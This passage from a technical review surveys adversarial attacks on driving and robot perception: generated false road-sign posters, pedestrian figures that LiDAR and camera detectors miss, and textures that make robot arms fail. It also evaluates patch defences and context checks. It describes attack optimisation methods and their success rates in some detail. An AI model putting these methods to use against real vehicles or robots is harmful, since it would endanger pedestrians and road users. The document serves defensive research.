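| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 87% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 41% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 62% | 100% |

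In the physical test, DETR reported the false stop sign in 99% of the filmed frames, compared with only 42% of the digital composites, where the picture was at most 150 pixels wide. YOLOv4 reported it in 64% of the filmed frames and 78.6% of the composites. A gap between digital and physical results can therefore come from one test using easier views as much as from the effect of printing.

Ma and colleagues also drove two commercial cars from different brands past posters for the 5 km/h limit and a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car made ten passes per set-up on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either ahead of the car or to one side. The cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time. This test provides stronger evidence than the earlier Tesla test because the researchers repeated each set-up and moved the car away between passes to clear its memory.

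The car's display doesn't show what the car would have done, and no real car braked for a poster. The evidence about braking comes from a driving simulator, where a DiffSign stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. SIB, an older pixel-based attack, never made it stop, because the simulated car recognised that sign only at short range. The tests on real cars used different signs from the simulator test.

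In the user study that included the prompt-only signs, 21% of participants saw a real stop sign in the DiffSign images, so most people would disagree with the detector. When asked whether the image was "likely to appear in daily life", only 41% said yes, though that was higher than the 18% for prompt-only images without the word "STOP". The question measures how ordinary an image seems, not whether a driver would notice the poster.

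### OBJVanish: people that a LiDAR detector misses

A LiDAR times laser pulses to measure distance and returns a cloud of 3D points. It also records how strongly each pulse was reflected, but it doesn't capture colour as a camera does. An attack on LiDAR usually has to change an object's shape, so a text-to-3D model is more useful here than an image generator.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVANISH*, first tested which changes to pedestrians most affect detection. In the driving simulator CARLA, they altered the structure and reflectivity of digital pedestrians or gave them objects to carry. Six detectors found the unaltered pedestrians 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the detector and the scene, but found those carrying objects only 10% to 38% of the time. The other changes had smaller effects on average and barely affected some detectors.

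The attack therefore searches for combinations of a person and an object. Its prompt first describes a standing person, then adds a verb, an object and a pose, such as "holding", "an umbrella" and "above the head". Seven verbs, 13 objects and eight poses give 728 combinations.

Gradient-based optimization needs values it can change gradually, which words are not, so Li and colleagues give the verbs, objects and poses in the prompts adjustable weights. The weight of a full prompt is the product of its three parts' weights, and the text-to-3D model receives a weighted mixture of the prompts' embeddings. Gumbel-Softmax pushes each set of weights towards a single choice. The model generates a figure, the software places it in a LiDAR scene, and the attack takes the detector's highest confidence among the boxes that overlap the figure. It then uses the gradient of that confidence to adjust the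 weights, which requires white-box access, and repeats the process for 300 steps.

In simulation, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against PointRCNN, the detector used for optimisation, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier attack. Averaged over all six detectors, the rate was 87.7%. Random prompts from the same list achieved 71.0%, so the search added about 17 percentage points over an arbitrary carried object. Searching only for the verb achieved 62.8%, worse than choosing at random, which suggests that the attack's success depends mostly on the object and its position.

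The researchers then went to a test field, where a stationary vehicle carried a 128-beam LiDAR. They had a person carry a real prop in an arrangement chosen to match the generated one, rather than building the generated figures. The person walked towards the vehicle or across its path. They tried ten poses, with detectors they had fine-tuned on frames from the site.

The detectors missed the person 82% to 91% of the time when the person walked towards the vehicle, and 72% to 83% of the time when the person walked across its path. PointRCNN's miss rate was 84.6% when the person walked towards the vehicle, ten percentage points lower than in simulation. Miss rates were higher with 32 beams than with 128, which makes sense because fewer points describe the body. But the paper describes only a 128-beam sensor, so the results for fewer beams may come from thinned-out scans.

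### Agent-OBJ and sensor redundancy

Many self-driving systems combine a camera with LiDAR in the hope that one will detect what the other misses. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-OBJ* with a pedestrian figure designed to fool two detectors at once: YOLOv10x, which uses only camera images, and MambaFusion, which combines camera images with LiDAR points.

The attack keeps a base prompt for a standing person fixed and edits two others, one for shape, such as a bag in the hand, and one for appearance, such as clothing. A generator draws the figure from four sides using the base and shape prompts, and a second model restyles the four images together using the appearance prompt. Because the two edited prompts are separate, the attack can change what the LiDAR measures and what the camera sees independently.

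Another model turns the four images into a 3D object by Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many small, soft-edged ellipsoids, each with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. Software can render the ellipsoids as a camera image or sample points from them for a simulated LiDAR scan, so the camera and LiDAR data show the same object.

The attacker sees only the detectors' final boxes and confidence scores. A language model, Qwen2.5, reads the recent prompts and scores and then adds, replaces or removes a phrase. The attack keeps the edit if the total loss falls. Each figure goes through 100 rounds, with two detectors and four viewing angles per round, for a total of 800 queries. The loss is

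L = L_attack + 0.1 · L_natural + 0.1 · L_views

The first term is the amount by which each detector's confidence exceeds its threshold, summed over the two detectors and averaged over the four angles. The second term penalises an unnatural shape. It compares the figure's height, width and length with those of an average pedestrian, and it uses a neural network to measure how far the figure's point cloud is from the most similar of 71,073 pedestrians in the nuScenes driving dataset. The third term is the standard deviation of the attack loss across the four angles, which penalises a figure that works from only one side.

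In the earlier three-view example with a threshold of 0.3, design A exceeds the threshold by 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and design B exceeds it by 0.1 in every view. B scores better on both the average and the stability penalty, even though the detector finds B from all sides and misses A from the front. Preferring B can still be sensible during a search, because one more good edit might bring it below the threshold in every view.

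Li and colleagues rendered the figures into 50 nuScenes frames, 5 to 15 m ahead of the car. They built no physical objects, so every result here is from simulation. The last column of the table is the product of the two detectors' separate miss rates, which is the joint miss rate to expect if their misses were independent.

| Figure | Camera misses | Fusion misses | Both miss | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
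| Not optimised | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Random edits | 14% | 35% | 14% | 5% |
| Optimised against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% | 18% |
| Optimised against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% | 13% |
| Optimised against both | 68% | 96% | 64% | 65% |

A second detector worked well against the ordinary figures, which both detectors missed in 1% of cases. It also caught most figures optimised against only one detector. It failed against the full attack, where both detectors missed the figure in 64% of cases.

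The joint miss rate of 64% doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that the attack exploits the way fusion detectors couple the two sensors. It is the lowest joint rate possible given separate miss rates of 68% and 96% (68 + 96 − 100), so the detectors did not tend to fail together more than expected. Redundancy failed because the attack made each detector fail most of the time. The test of redundancy was also incomplete, since both detectors use the camera and neither relies on LiDAR alone.

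The figures kept working against other detectors without further optimisation. Replacing YOLOv10x with the detector DINO gave a joint rate of 53.7%, and replacing MambaFusion with BEVFusion gave 66.2%. The 66.2% can't be quite right if all the rates come from the same trials, because the separate rates of 68.0% and 98.7% imply a joint rate of at least 66.7%. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

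Removing the shape penalty raised the joint rate from 64.0% to 80.4%, as expected, because requiring realism usually lowers it. Removing the stability penalty instead lowered the rate to 30.5%, even though the search then had fewer restrictions. The stability penalty probably helped steer the search away from objects that looked promising from one side but couldn't be improved from the others.

### A missed pedestrian, or a poor one?

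If a text-to-3D model generates a lump with an umbrella floating beside it, a detector that reports no pedestrian may be right. The generator used for OBJVanish made mistakes like this, including figures whose shape was inconsistent from different sides. A missed detection counts as an error under the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example only if people would call the figure a pedestrian.

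Agent-OBJ includes no human evaluation of its figures. Before any optimisation, the fusion detector missed 20% of them and the camera detector missed 5%, so some may have had unconvincing shapes. The success measure also counts a figure as detected only if its box is labelled as a pedestrian. An attack would therefore count as successful if the detector labelled the figure as a traffic cone, even though a car would still have a reason to slow down.

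Some evidence suggests that strange shapes aren't the main cause of the misses. The neural network rated the randomly edited figures and those optimised without the shape penalty about equally far from real pedestrians, at 0.35 and 0.36. Yet both detectors missed the random ones 14% of the time and the optimised ones 80% of the time. The full attack's figures were much closer to real pedestrians, at 0.12, compared with 0.08 for figures that nobody had optimised. A network's measure of point clouds is a weak substitute for human judgement, but if odd shapes alone explained the misses, the detectors should have missed the randomly edited figures much more often.

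The OBJVanish field test avoids the problem because the detectors missed a living person, and a car that fails to detect a person has made a mistake whatever that person is carrying. The mistake may not require an attacker, though. In simulation, detectors missed 80.4% of pedestrians with plain blocks in front of the torso, 78.1% with blocks over the feet, and 52.3% with blocks over the head. Someone carrying a large box home could cause the same failure by accident. These detectors seem to have a general weakness with partly hidden people, which the prompt search finds and makes somewhat worse.

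### Tex3D: textures that disrupt robots

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) repainted ordinary objects that a robot arm had to handle but left their shapes unchanged, so there is little doubt about what each object is. The targets were vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output the arm's next movement. The attack optimises the object's colours directly with the model's gradients, without a text prompt.

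The robot simulator doesn't provide gradients for an object's appearance, so Chen and colleagues draw the object with separate software that does, using the same position, camera and lighting, and paste it into the simulator's picture. The attack also has to keep working for hundreds of frames. It gives more weight to moments when the view changes quickly. In one example, the grasp had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement 0.20. For physical use, the researchers add EoT, varying the pose, viewpoint, distance, brightness, contrast and blur.

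The table gives average task failure rates for four models tested on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, with 50 trials per task. In the last column, the attacker tries to steer the arm along a chosen path.

| Robot model | Normal objects | Random noise | Tex3D, any failure | Tex3D, chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
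| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The highest failure rate for any group of tasks was 96.7%, for OpenVLA. The rates count failed tasks, not arrivals at the place the attacker chose, even in the last column. The random-noise control shows that an unfamiliar surface alone causes few of the failures. Textures also transferred to other models, but less well to unrelated designs. Textures optimised on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail 28% to 37% of the time.

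Chen and colleagues 3D-printed plain and adversarial objects and ran 100 trials per task with a real arm and one camera. The arm failed 66.8% to 67.6% of the time with the adversarial objects, compared with 80.8% to 88.1% in simulation when the researchers varied the camera angle and the object's position and rotation. Flat patches lost more of their effect, with failure rates dropping from 100% in an unchanged simulation to between 40.8% and 50.8% with the real arm. Adding EoT to the patches raised the real-arm rates modestly, to between 49.8% and 56.6%.

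The share of the 67% due to the texture depends on how often the same arm drops or misplaces the plain printed objects. In simulation, that baseline failure rate ranged from 3% to 24% across models, so it could matter considerably.

### How comparable are these results?

The success rates of these attacks look alike but measure different things.

| Attack | What counts as success | Simulated or digital result | Physical result |
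|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSign (stop sign, YOLOv5) | False sign in an image or video frame | 82% | 48% to 85%, depending on light |
| OBJVanish (PointRCNN) | No matching box for the person | 95% | 78% to 85%, depending on direction |
| Agent-OBJ | Two detectors miss one figure | 64% | None |
| Tex3D (OpenVLA in simulation) | Robot fails its task | 81% to 88% | About 67% |

Liang and colleagues designed their framework to put such numbers on a common scale. They optimised a patch against each of 11 models, six detectors and five small vision-language models that can locate objects, and placed it on people in photographs. Covering part of a person can cause a miss whatever the patch looks like. They therefore count only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size:

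conditional success rate = (1/|G|) · Σ f_i

G is the set of those images, and f_i is 1 if the adversarial patch makes the model miss the person in image i and 0 otherwise. If a model detects 90 of 100 people behind the grey patch, then fails to detect 45 of those 90 when the adversarial patch replaces it, the rate is 50%, because the ten people it missed with the grey patch don't count.

*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) optimised a 3D object to disrupt the detection of nearby vehicles and compared it with a plain grey cylinder. The object was post-like, 2 m tall and not made from text. For the detector BEVDet, average precision was 0.309 with neither object, 0.275 with the cylinder and 0.160 with the adversarial object. Ordinary obstruction therefore accounted for about a fifth of the drop.

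Their simulation also had to let cars and other things hide the adversarial object when they stood in front of it. When it did, the attack made BEVDet miss 51.5% of the vehicles it had detected with the grey cylinder in the scene. When the software always drew the adversarial object in front, the figure was 65.7%. In a physical demonstration by Li and colleagues, the object shifted a car's predicted position in one case and caused a false detection of a car in another. The grey cylinder in the same place caused neither error. These examples show that the effect can occur outside a simulation, but not how often.

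OBJVanish most needs a control of this kind. A person carrying a plain panel of the same size would show how much of the field result comes from obstruction. The equivalent control for Tex3D is the plain printed object, and for DiffSign an ordinary advertising poster in the same place.

Even with the control, the conditional success rates reported by Liang and colleagues varied widely with the test. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, the rate was 20.1% when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct and 95.6% when it needed 0.9. Rewording the request to another model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, raised its rate from 9.2% to 42.7%. On street images from Waymo's cars, which were not used in the optimisation, the rate rose from 61.9% to 80.4% for the detector RT-DETRv2 but fell from 55.2% to 15.4% for PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two papers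 may therefore come from the scoring rules or the choice of images.

The word "physical" also doesn't show that an attack was tested on real objects. Liang and colleagues chose patches that could be printed and worn, but applied them all digitally, without printing or photographing any. They state that "physical" refers to the threat, not the test. Their framework can make physical results easier to compare once researchers use it with real objects, but their own results don't measure how much less effective an attack becomes when a patch is printed and photographed.

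They also divide failures by the model's output: no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. They argue that a missing box is the least dangerous because the rest of the system can detect that something went wrong. This is true if the system has already registered that a person is there. But on an ordinary road, a car's detector gives the same output for a missed person as for an empty road, and both OBJVanish and Agent-OBJ are designed to cause that error.

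## Can a defence find or remove a generated object in an image?

An operator can try to protect a recognition system with software that searches every image for adversarial content before the system processes it. The software then covers the content, repaints it or rejects the whole image. Researchers developed nearly all of these defences for adversarial patches, mostly square ones on people's clothing. They have tested a few on realistic generated pictures, but none of the tests described here used a free-standing object such as the leaves or the traffic cone.

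The defences rely on one or more of three assumptions. The first is that the attack is small enough for a mask to cover it while leaving enough of the scene to analyse. The second is that the attack has an unusual texture, with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The third is that it lies outside the distribution of natural images, meaning its pixels form combinations that rarely occur in photographs.

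Realistic objects weaken the assumptions about texture and distribution. Generated leaves have much the same fine detail as real ones and come from a model trained on photographs. The attack's guidance may still make them somewhat unusual, so the distribution assumption may still partly hold. Whether the size assumption holds depends on the attack. A picture on a shirt is small, but the posters that look like road measured 2 m by 4 m, and the depth attack worked best with four objects in separate places.

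### NAPGuard: a detector for patches

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the object detector YOLOv5 into a patch detector by giving it a single class, "patch". They trained and tested it on a dataset of 9,266 images with 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking.

Their method assumes that the part of a patch that fools a detector is mostly high-frequency detail, where brightness changes sharply over a few pixels. In a natural-looking patch this detail resembles the surroundings, so the patch is hard to pick out. During training they therefore sharpen each image x:

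G(x) = x − ∇²x

The Laplacian ∇²x measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, so subtracting it exaggerates edges in the patch and the background alike. The patch detector learns from both versions, using the loss

L = 0.6 · L_original + 0.4 · L_sharpened + 10 · L_features

The first two terms penalise missed or misplaced patches in each version. The third penalises differences between the features the network extracts from the two versions, which trains the network to find a patch even when the background is just as sharp. On a new image, NAPGuard first blurs areas rich in gradual, natural detail so that any adversarial pattern stands out.

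Wu and colleagues scored NAPGuard by average precision at locating patches. It scored 98.7% on the diffusion patches of Lin and colleagues, compared with 54.5% for an ordinary YOLOv5 patch detector. On GAN patches, it scored 88.3%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary detector. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training, which alone raised the overall score from 76.8% to 91.9%, while blurring alone raised it only to 77.2%. The paper's headline gain of 60 percentage points on natural-looking patches is over an older method, and the gain over the ordinary patch detector was 38 points.

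The results depend heavily on the photographs. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard scored 99.5% on INRIA but 43% to 58% on higher-resolution datasets, where it often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch. The patches came from the same attack in each case, so the score probably dropped because the people and their patches were small in the frame.

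### DisPatch: regenerating the image

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as a reference for what ordinary images look like, so its defence, DisPatch, doesn't have to learn what patches look like, unlike a patch detector. DisPatch lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares over the image. An inpainting model repaints the white squares using the black ones as context, then repaints the black squares using the white ones. The repainted squares together form a complete regenerated image, R.

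R can't replace the input directly, because regeneration may damage small objects. DisPatch therefore measures how much each pixel changed, smooths the result, and sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little. With M equal to 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, the cleaned image is

output = z(1 − M) + R M

where z is the image from the camera. This is the formula for inserting an adversarial object, with regenerated content in the object's place. The sorting step always produces two groups, so DisPatch also repaints parts of images that contain no attack.

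On INRIA, three hiding attacks lowered the average precision of three detectors to a mean of 68.6%, and DisPatch raised it to 89.3%. PAD, the next-best defence, reached 87.2%. On images without an attack, DisPatch raised average precision slightly, from 93.9% to 95.1%, but average recall fell from 71.8% to 70.5%. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues suggest that regeneration makes the images more like the detectors' training data, since the diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on COCO. Images that look very different from COCO's might not benefit in the same way.

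In a physical test with a 12-inch printed patch, DisPatch cut the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 from 80–100% to 17–26%, depending on the light. It did less well against patches meant to create false objects. On 873 photographs of printed patches, it lowered the success rate of attacks with no chosen label from 42.4% to 24.8%, about the same as another defence, NutNet.

These tests included a patch made by a GAN but none made by a diffusion model. This gap is important because DisPatch looks for pixels that a diffusion model would generate differently. If the attacker made the patch with a similar model, regeneration might change it too little for DisPatch to replace it.

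DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 4 m. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues recommend the defence mainly for recorded video.

### ObjectSeeker: a guarantee against one patch

Both of these defences have to identify the adversarial pixels and can fail to do so. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the patch without locating it. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides and runs it again. If a line misses the patch, the whole patch lies on one side, so one of the two masked images doesn't contain it. ObjectSeeker then adds the objects found in the masked images to those found in the original.

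If a pedestrian stands on the left of an image and a patch hangs on a wall on the right, the software can black out everything to the right of a vertical line between them. This removes the patch, whatever its pattern, and keeps the whole pedestrian. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, blacking out everything below a line just above it leaves only the head and shoulders, so the defence works only if the detector can recognise a person from those.

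To certify an object in an image, a procedure checks whether the detector would still find it wherever a patch might be, within a stated range of patch sizes and shapes. If the object passes, no patch in that range can hide it, even if the attacker has white-box access to the detector and the defence. The guarantee applies only to objects that pass and only to hiding attacks that use a single patch. It does not protect against false objects or against a generated object larger than the stated range.

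Researchers disagree about how well ObjectSeeker works when an image contains several patches. In the DisPatch tests, which put a patch on every person, it lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN and DETR from 70% to 50%. It also lowered their precision on clean images from 95% to 90%. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that it worked almost as well against two patches as against one. On YOLOv3, it scored 69.2% with one patch and 68.9% with two, compared with 32.2% and 29.8% without a defence. They warn that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

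An attack can also cover too much of the image for any line to isolate it. *Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, 2025) applied an adversarial texture to a full scene. The texture reduced YOLOv5s's recall of people by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 with ObjectSeeker active. In a physical test on a 70-inch monitor, it prevented detection in 70% of video frames. These results are consistent with ObjectSeeker's certificate, which doesn't cover a texture that fills the scene, but they show that the defence gives little protection outside the certificate's limits.

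### Eleven defences under the same conditions

Defences are hard to compare when each paper uses its own attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences without guarantees and two certified ones. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then applied each patch to 1,000 photographs, producing 94,000 images. Most of the attacks were meant to hide people from the detectors.

The table gives average precision for detecting people, averaged over all 11 detectors, with each of six of the nine defences that have no guarantee. The worst case is the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector. The clean-image results come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025).

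| Defence | How it finds a patch | Under attack | Worst case | Clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | 92.7% | – |
| NutNet | Looks for blocks that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Looks for segments that don't match their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% | 0.46 s |
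| LGS | Looks for abrupt pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% | 0.83 s |
| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% | 0.04 s |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% | 12 s |

Zheng and colleagues rank NutNet first. The top three defences perform almost equally on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result and is much faster than PAD. NAPGuard hardly affects clean images. DIFFender's low score is less reliable because the researchers had to rebuild the defence from incomplete code. They did not test DisPatch.

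NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, while NutNet was only average. However, a defence can disable a patch without outlining it perfectly, and it can outline a patch well but still leave the person undetected. NAPGuard's original scores for locating patches therefore don't measure protection.

Many of the other defences overtook PAD in the physical test, which used 30 printed patches and 540 frames from a phone camera. PAD still removed the patches, but it also misidentified people as patches and removed them. All the defences did worst when the camera was within about 30° of straight on. In the physical tests by Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, PAD did better than NutNet with Faster R-CNN but worse in two of three settings with YOLOv3, so PAD's weakness may depend on the detector.

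### Why natural-looking patches are harder to remove

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard raised the detectors' score by 42.6 percentage points against T-SEA, a patch made without regard to appearance, but by only 2.8 points against the diffusion patches of Lin and colleagues.

The difference is partly due to the diffusion patches doing less damage. Without a defence, the score was 71.2% with them and 36.6% with T-SEA. But if the clean score was about 93% in both cases, NAPGuard recovered roughly three quarters of the loss from T-SEA and only an eighth of the loss from the diffusion patches. NutNet did better against the diffusion patches, raising the score by 10.1 points to 81.3%.

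Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are hard to find because their data distribution differs statistically from that of other patches. Wu and colleagues had attributed the difficulty to high-frequency detail that resembles the surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural-looking patches and others.

However, among patches optimised against Faster R-CNN, the natural-looking ones were less like clean images than the others were, as roughly measured by FID. The two natural-looking kinds had FIDs of 156 and 159 from clean images, while the other three ranged from 91 to 127. The defences may therefore miss natural-looking patches mainly because they had trained on different patches.

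The retraining results support that explanation. Training on the new dataset raised NAPGuard's score on the diffusion patches from 71.4% to 85.7%. On AdvCloak, a patch left out of the training data, SAC's score rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, but another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

Results for patches left out of training are more informative, because an attacker can generate a new object from a new prompt instead of reusing a familiar one. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) found that simple classifiers using features from the VGG16 network were 97% to 100% accurate on new COCO photographs when they had trained on the same patch. On unfamiliar patches, features from a vision transformer worked better. A test with familiar patches can therefore favour the wrong defence.

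### Defences against DiffSign's road signs

Ma and colleagues came closest to testing defences on a realistic generated object when they ran existing defences on their DiffSign pictures, generated posters that detectors identify as road signs. With NAPGuard, the attack succeeded 83% of the time, about the same as without a defence. SAC lowered the rate to 58% and NutNet to 44%.

NutNet's result is less useful than it appears because, with NutNet active, the detector found only 4% of genuine traffic signs, compared with 97% with NAPGuard. On photographs of people, NutNet had lowered average precision by only about three points, so the harm a defence does to detection on clean images can vary greatly with the task. A road sign is a flat panel with strong colours and sharp edges, much like a patch. Ma and colleagues explain that the generated and genuine signs differ too little for these defences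 to separate them, so the defences tend to remove both or keep both.

Ma and colleagues also tried ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning is consistent with the features the model used to classify it. It caught the pictures without text but missed those containing text, even though people may not be able to read that text. At high strength, simple filters such as blurring, added noise and JPEG compression stopped some attacks, but not reliably enough for the researchers to recommend them.

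A proposed remedy is to make sign detectors pay more attention to text. An attacker would then have to include a readable "STOP", and most people would recognise the picture as a stop sign. This could work against false stop signs, but it wouldn't help with signs that contain only a symbol.

### Attackers who know about the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker optimised the patch against the detector and ignored the defence. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. For example, LGS detects abrupt pixel changes, so an attacker can add a penalty for them to the loss and get a smoother patch that LGS misses. A natural-looking patch may already be smooth enough without this penalty.

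Testing a defence only against attacks that ignore it does not show whether it can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained fairly robust.

The researchers could not compute gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they used an indirect attack that made the patch resemble its surroundings in content and position. That attack failed, but a better one might succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences which only hide their gradients give "a false sense of security". Zheng and colleagues also attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness, but an attacker can average over many random runs, just as expectation over transformation averages over camera angles.

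Ma, Aldeen and colleagues tested DisPatch against an adaptive attack with the loss

L = L_attack + α · L_change

where L_change measures how much regeneration alters the patch. A patch that survives regeneration unchanged would not end up in the region that DisPatch replaces. As α rose from 0 to 5, DisPatch did replace less of the patch, but the patch also lost its effect. The score of undefended YOLOv3 rose from 49.8% to 85.7%, and with DisPatch it stayed at about 90% throughout. The gradients of the two terms pointed in conflicting directions almost all the time, so improving one usually worsened the other.

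This is encouraging, but the test covers only one strategy. The smallest α above zero was 0.5, which already weakened the attack considerably, so a smaller value might have struck a better balance. The patch also doesn't need to survive unchanged, as long as the cleaned image still fools the detector. An attacker could optimise for that directly by running the whole defence at every step. ObjectSeeker's certificate applies whatever strategy the attacker uses, but only within the certificate's limits.

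### When the object is really there

Removing a patch from a shirt is harmless because the detector only needs to find the person, but removing an inserted object may not be, because the object itself may matter to whoever is driving.

| Adversarial object | What is there | Effect of erasing it from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a shirt | A person | The detector may find the person again |
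| DiffSign poster | A poster | The false sign disappears, but so does the poster, which is an obstacle if it stands in the road |
| Traffic cone near a pedestrian | A cone | The pedestrian's estimated distance may return to normal, but the cone disappears |
| Agent-OBJ figure | A pedestrian, in simulation | The defence hides the pedestrian, as the attacker intended |

The usual scores would not show these errors. Zheng and colleagues' main results count only people, so deleting other objects does not lower a defence's score. In the DisPatch test on false objects, any box that is on a patch and above the confidence threshold counts as a success for the attacker, but a box labelled "traffic cone" would be correct for a generated cone.

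Blacking out the object doesn't reliably remove it either. In the photographs of printed patches, some detectors detected the areas PAD had blacked out as objects, much as Grounding DINO did with plain white ovals on a road.

An operator could run the detector on both the original and the cleaned image. Keeping every box from either image would recover hidden people but also keep false signs. Keeping only boxes that appear in both would remove false signs, but a person hidden in the original would stay hidden. The rule could differ by class, with the system reporting a pedestrian found in either image but a speed-limit sign only if it appears in both. That would require a defence that leaves genuine signs alone, but NutNet, the most effective of the three defences that Ma and colleagues tried on DiffSign, removed nearly all of them.

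DisPatch may suit inserted objects better because it repaints instead of erasing. Each pass leaves half of the squares unchanged, so a large cone would probably be repainted as a cone with slightly different fine detail. This could stop an attack that depends on that detail, but it would do little against one that depends on the object's overall shape or position, such as a box that hides a pedestrian's torso.

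## Do context checks, and training on generated objects, make models more robust?

Defences that search an image for suspicious pixels had trouble with realistic generated content. Two other approaches depend less on how the pixels look. A context check tests whether the objects a model detects make sense together, so it could reject a false stop sign in a kitchen even if the image looked natural. Adversarial training adds attacked or generated images, with the correct labels, to the model's training data.

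### Turning a scene into a sentence

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) built a context check called SCENE-BERT, described in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*. It divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid and turns each detected object into one word, which combines the object's label with the grid cell containing the centre of its bounding box. A car at the bottom left and a traffic light at the top centre become a two-word sentence. With COCO's 80 classes, there are 720 possible words.

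Yin and colleagues trained a language model of the BERT type on sentences made from the correct labels of ordinary photographs. The training hides some of the words, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To check a new image, SCENE-BERT hides each detected object in turn and records how much confidence f the language model gives to the label that the detector reported. The score for the whole scene is the lowest of these values:

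c = min(f₁, …, f_n)

One object that doesn't fit is therefore enough to give the scene a low score, and SCENE-BERT flags any image that scores below a threshold. It uses only labels and positions, so it works with any detector that has the same classes. It needs at least two objects in an image, and the researchers left out images with only one.

They tested it on attacks that changed pixels across the whole image. The table shows the results for the detector Faster R-CNN on two photograph collections. The measure is AUC, the chance that the check rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SCEME is the same group's earlier context check, which uses features from inside Faster R-CNN. Feature Squeeze ignores context and compares the detector's output before and after simplifying the image.

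| Photographs | Check | Changed label | Hidden object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| PASCAL VOC | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| PASCAL VOC | Feature Squeeze | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| COCO | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO | Feature Squeeze | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

SCENE-BERT did well when the attack added a wrong label, but was close to guessing when the attack hid an object in a COCO photograph. Those photographs contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, and removing one of seven or eight objects rarely makes the others look odd. Failing to detect these attacks is a serious weakness for driving, where a missed pedestrian is among the most dangerous errors. SCEME's score of 0.95 suggests that the detector's internal features, unlike a list of labels, still contain some trace of a hidden object.

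Yin and colleagues argue that the type of attack makes no difference, because SCENE-BERT doesn't take pixels as input. If so, their results should also apply to a printed object that causes the same wrong label. But some adversarial objects cause no wrong label. For example, a detector could correctly label both the pedestrian and the traffic cone that changed the pedestrian's estimated distance, and a context check would then miss the attack.

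The researchers describe two kinds of failure and call them a fundamental limitation. SCENE-BERT missed an attack that changed a person's label to "horse", because the resulting labels, person and horse, often appear together. It also flagged an ordinary photograph of a boat beside a cow, a combination that was rare or absent in its training data.

They reply that attacks that fit their context are harder to build and probably less harmful, giving the example of a stop sign mistaken for a yield sign. The claim about difficulty is reasonable, but the one about harm is weak, since a false stop sign at a junction also fits its context, as does a busy pavement with one pedestrian missing.

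### Choosing the threshold

Some invented scores show how these failures affect the choice of threshold.

| Scene as the detector reports it | Attacked? | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and a traffic light | No | 0.45 |
| Person, bicycle and dog | No | 0.25 |
| Sofa left on the pavement beside a car | No | 0.04 |
| Boat beside a cow | No | 0.02 |
| Traffic, with one car labelled as a boat | Yes | 0.01 |
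| False stop sign among cows | Yes | 0.03 |
| False stop sign at a junction | Yes | 0.30 |
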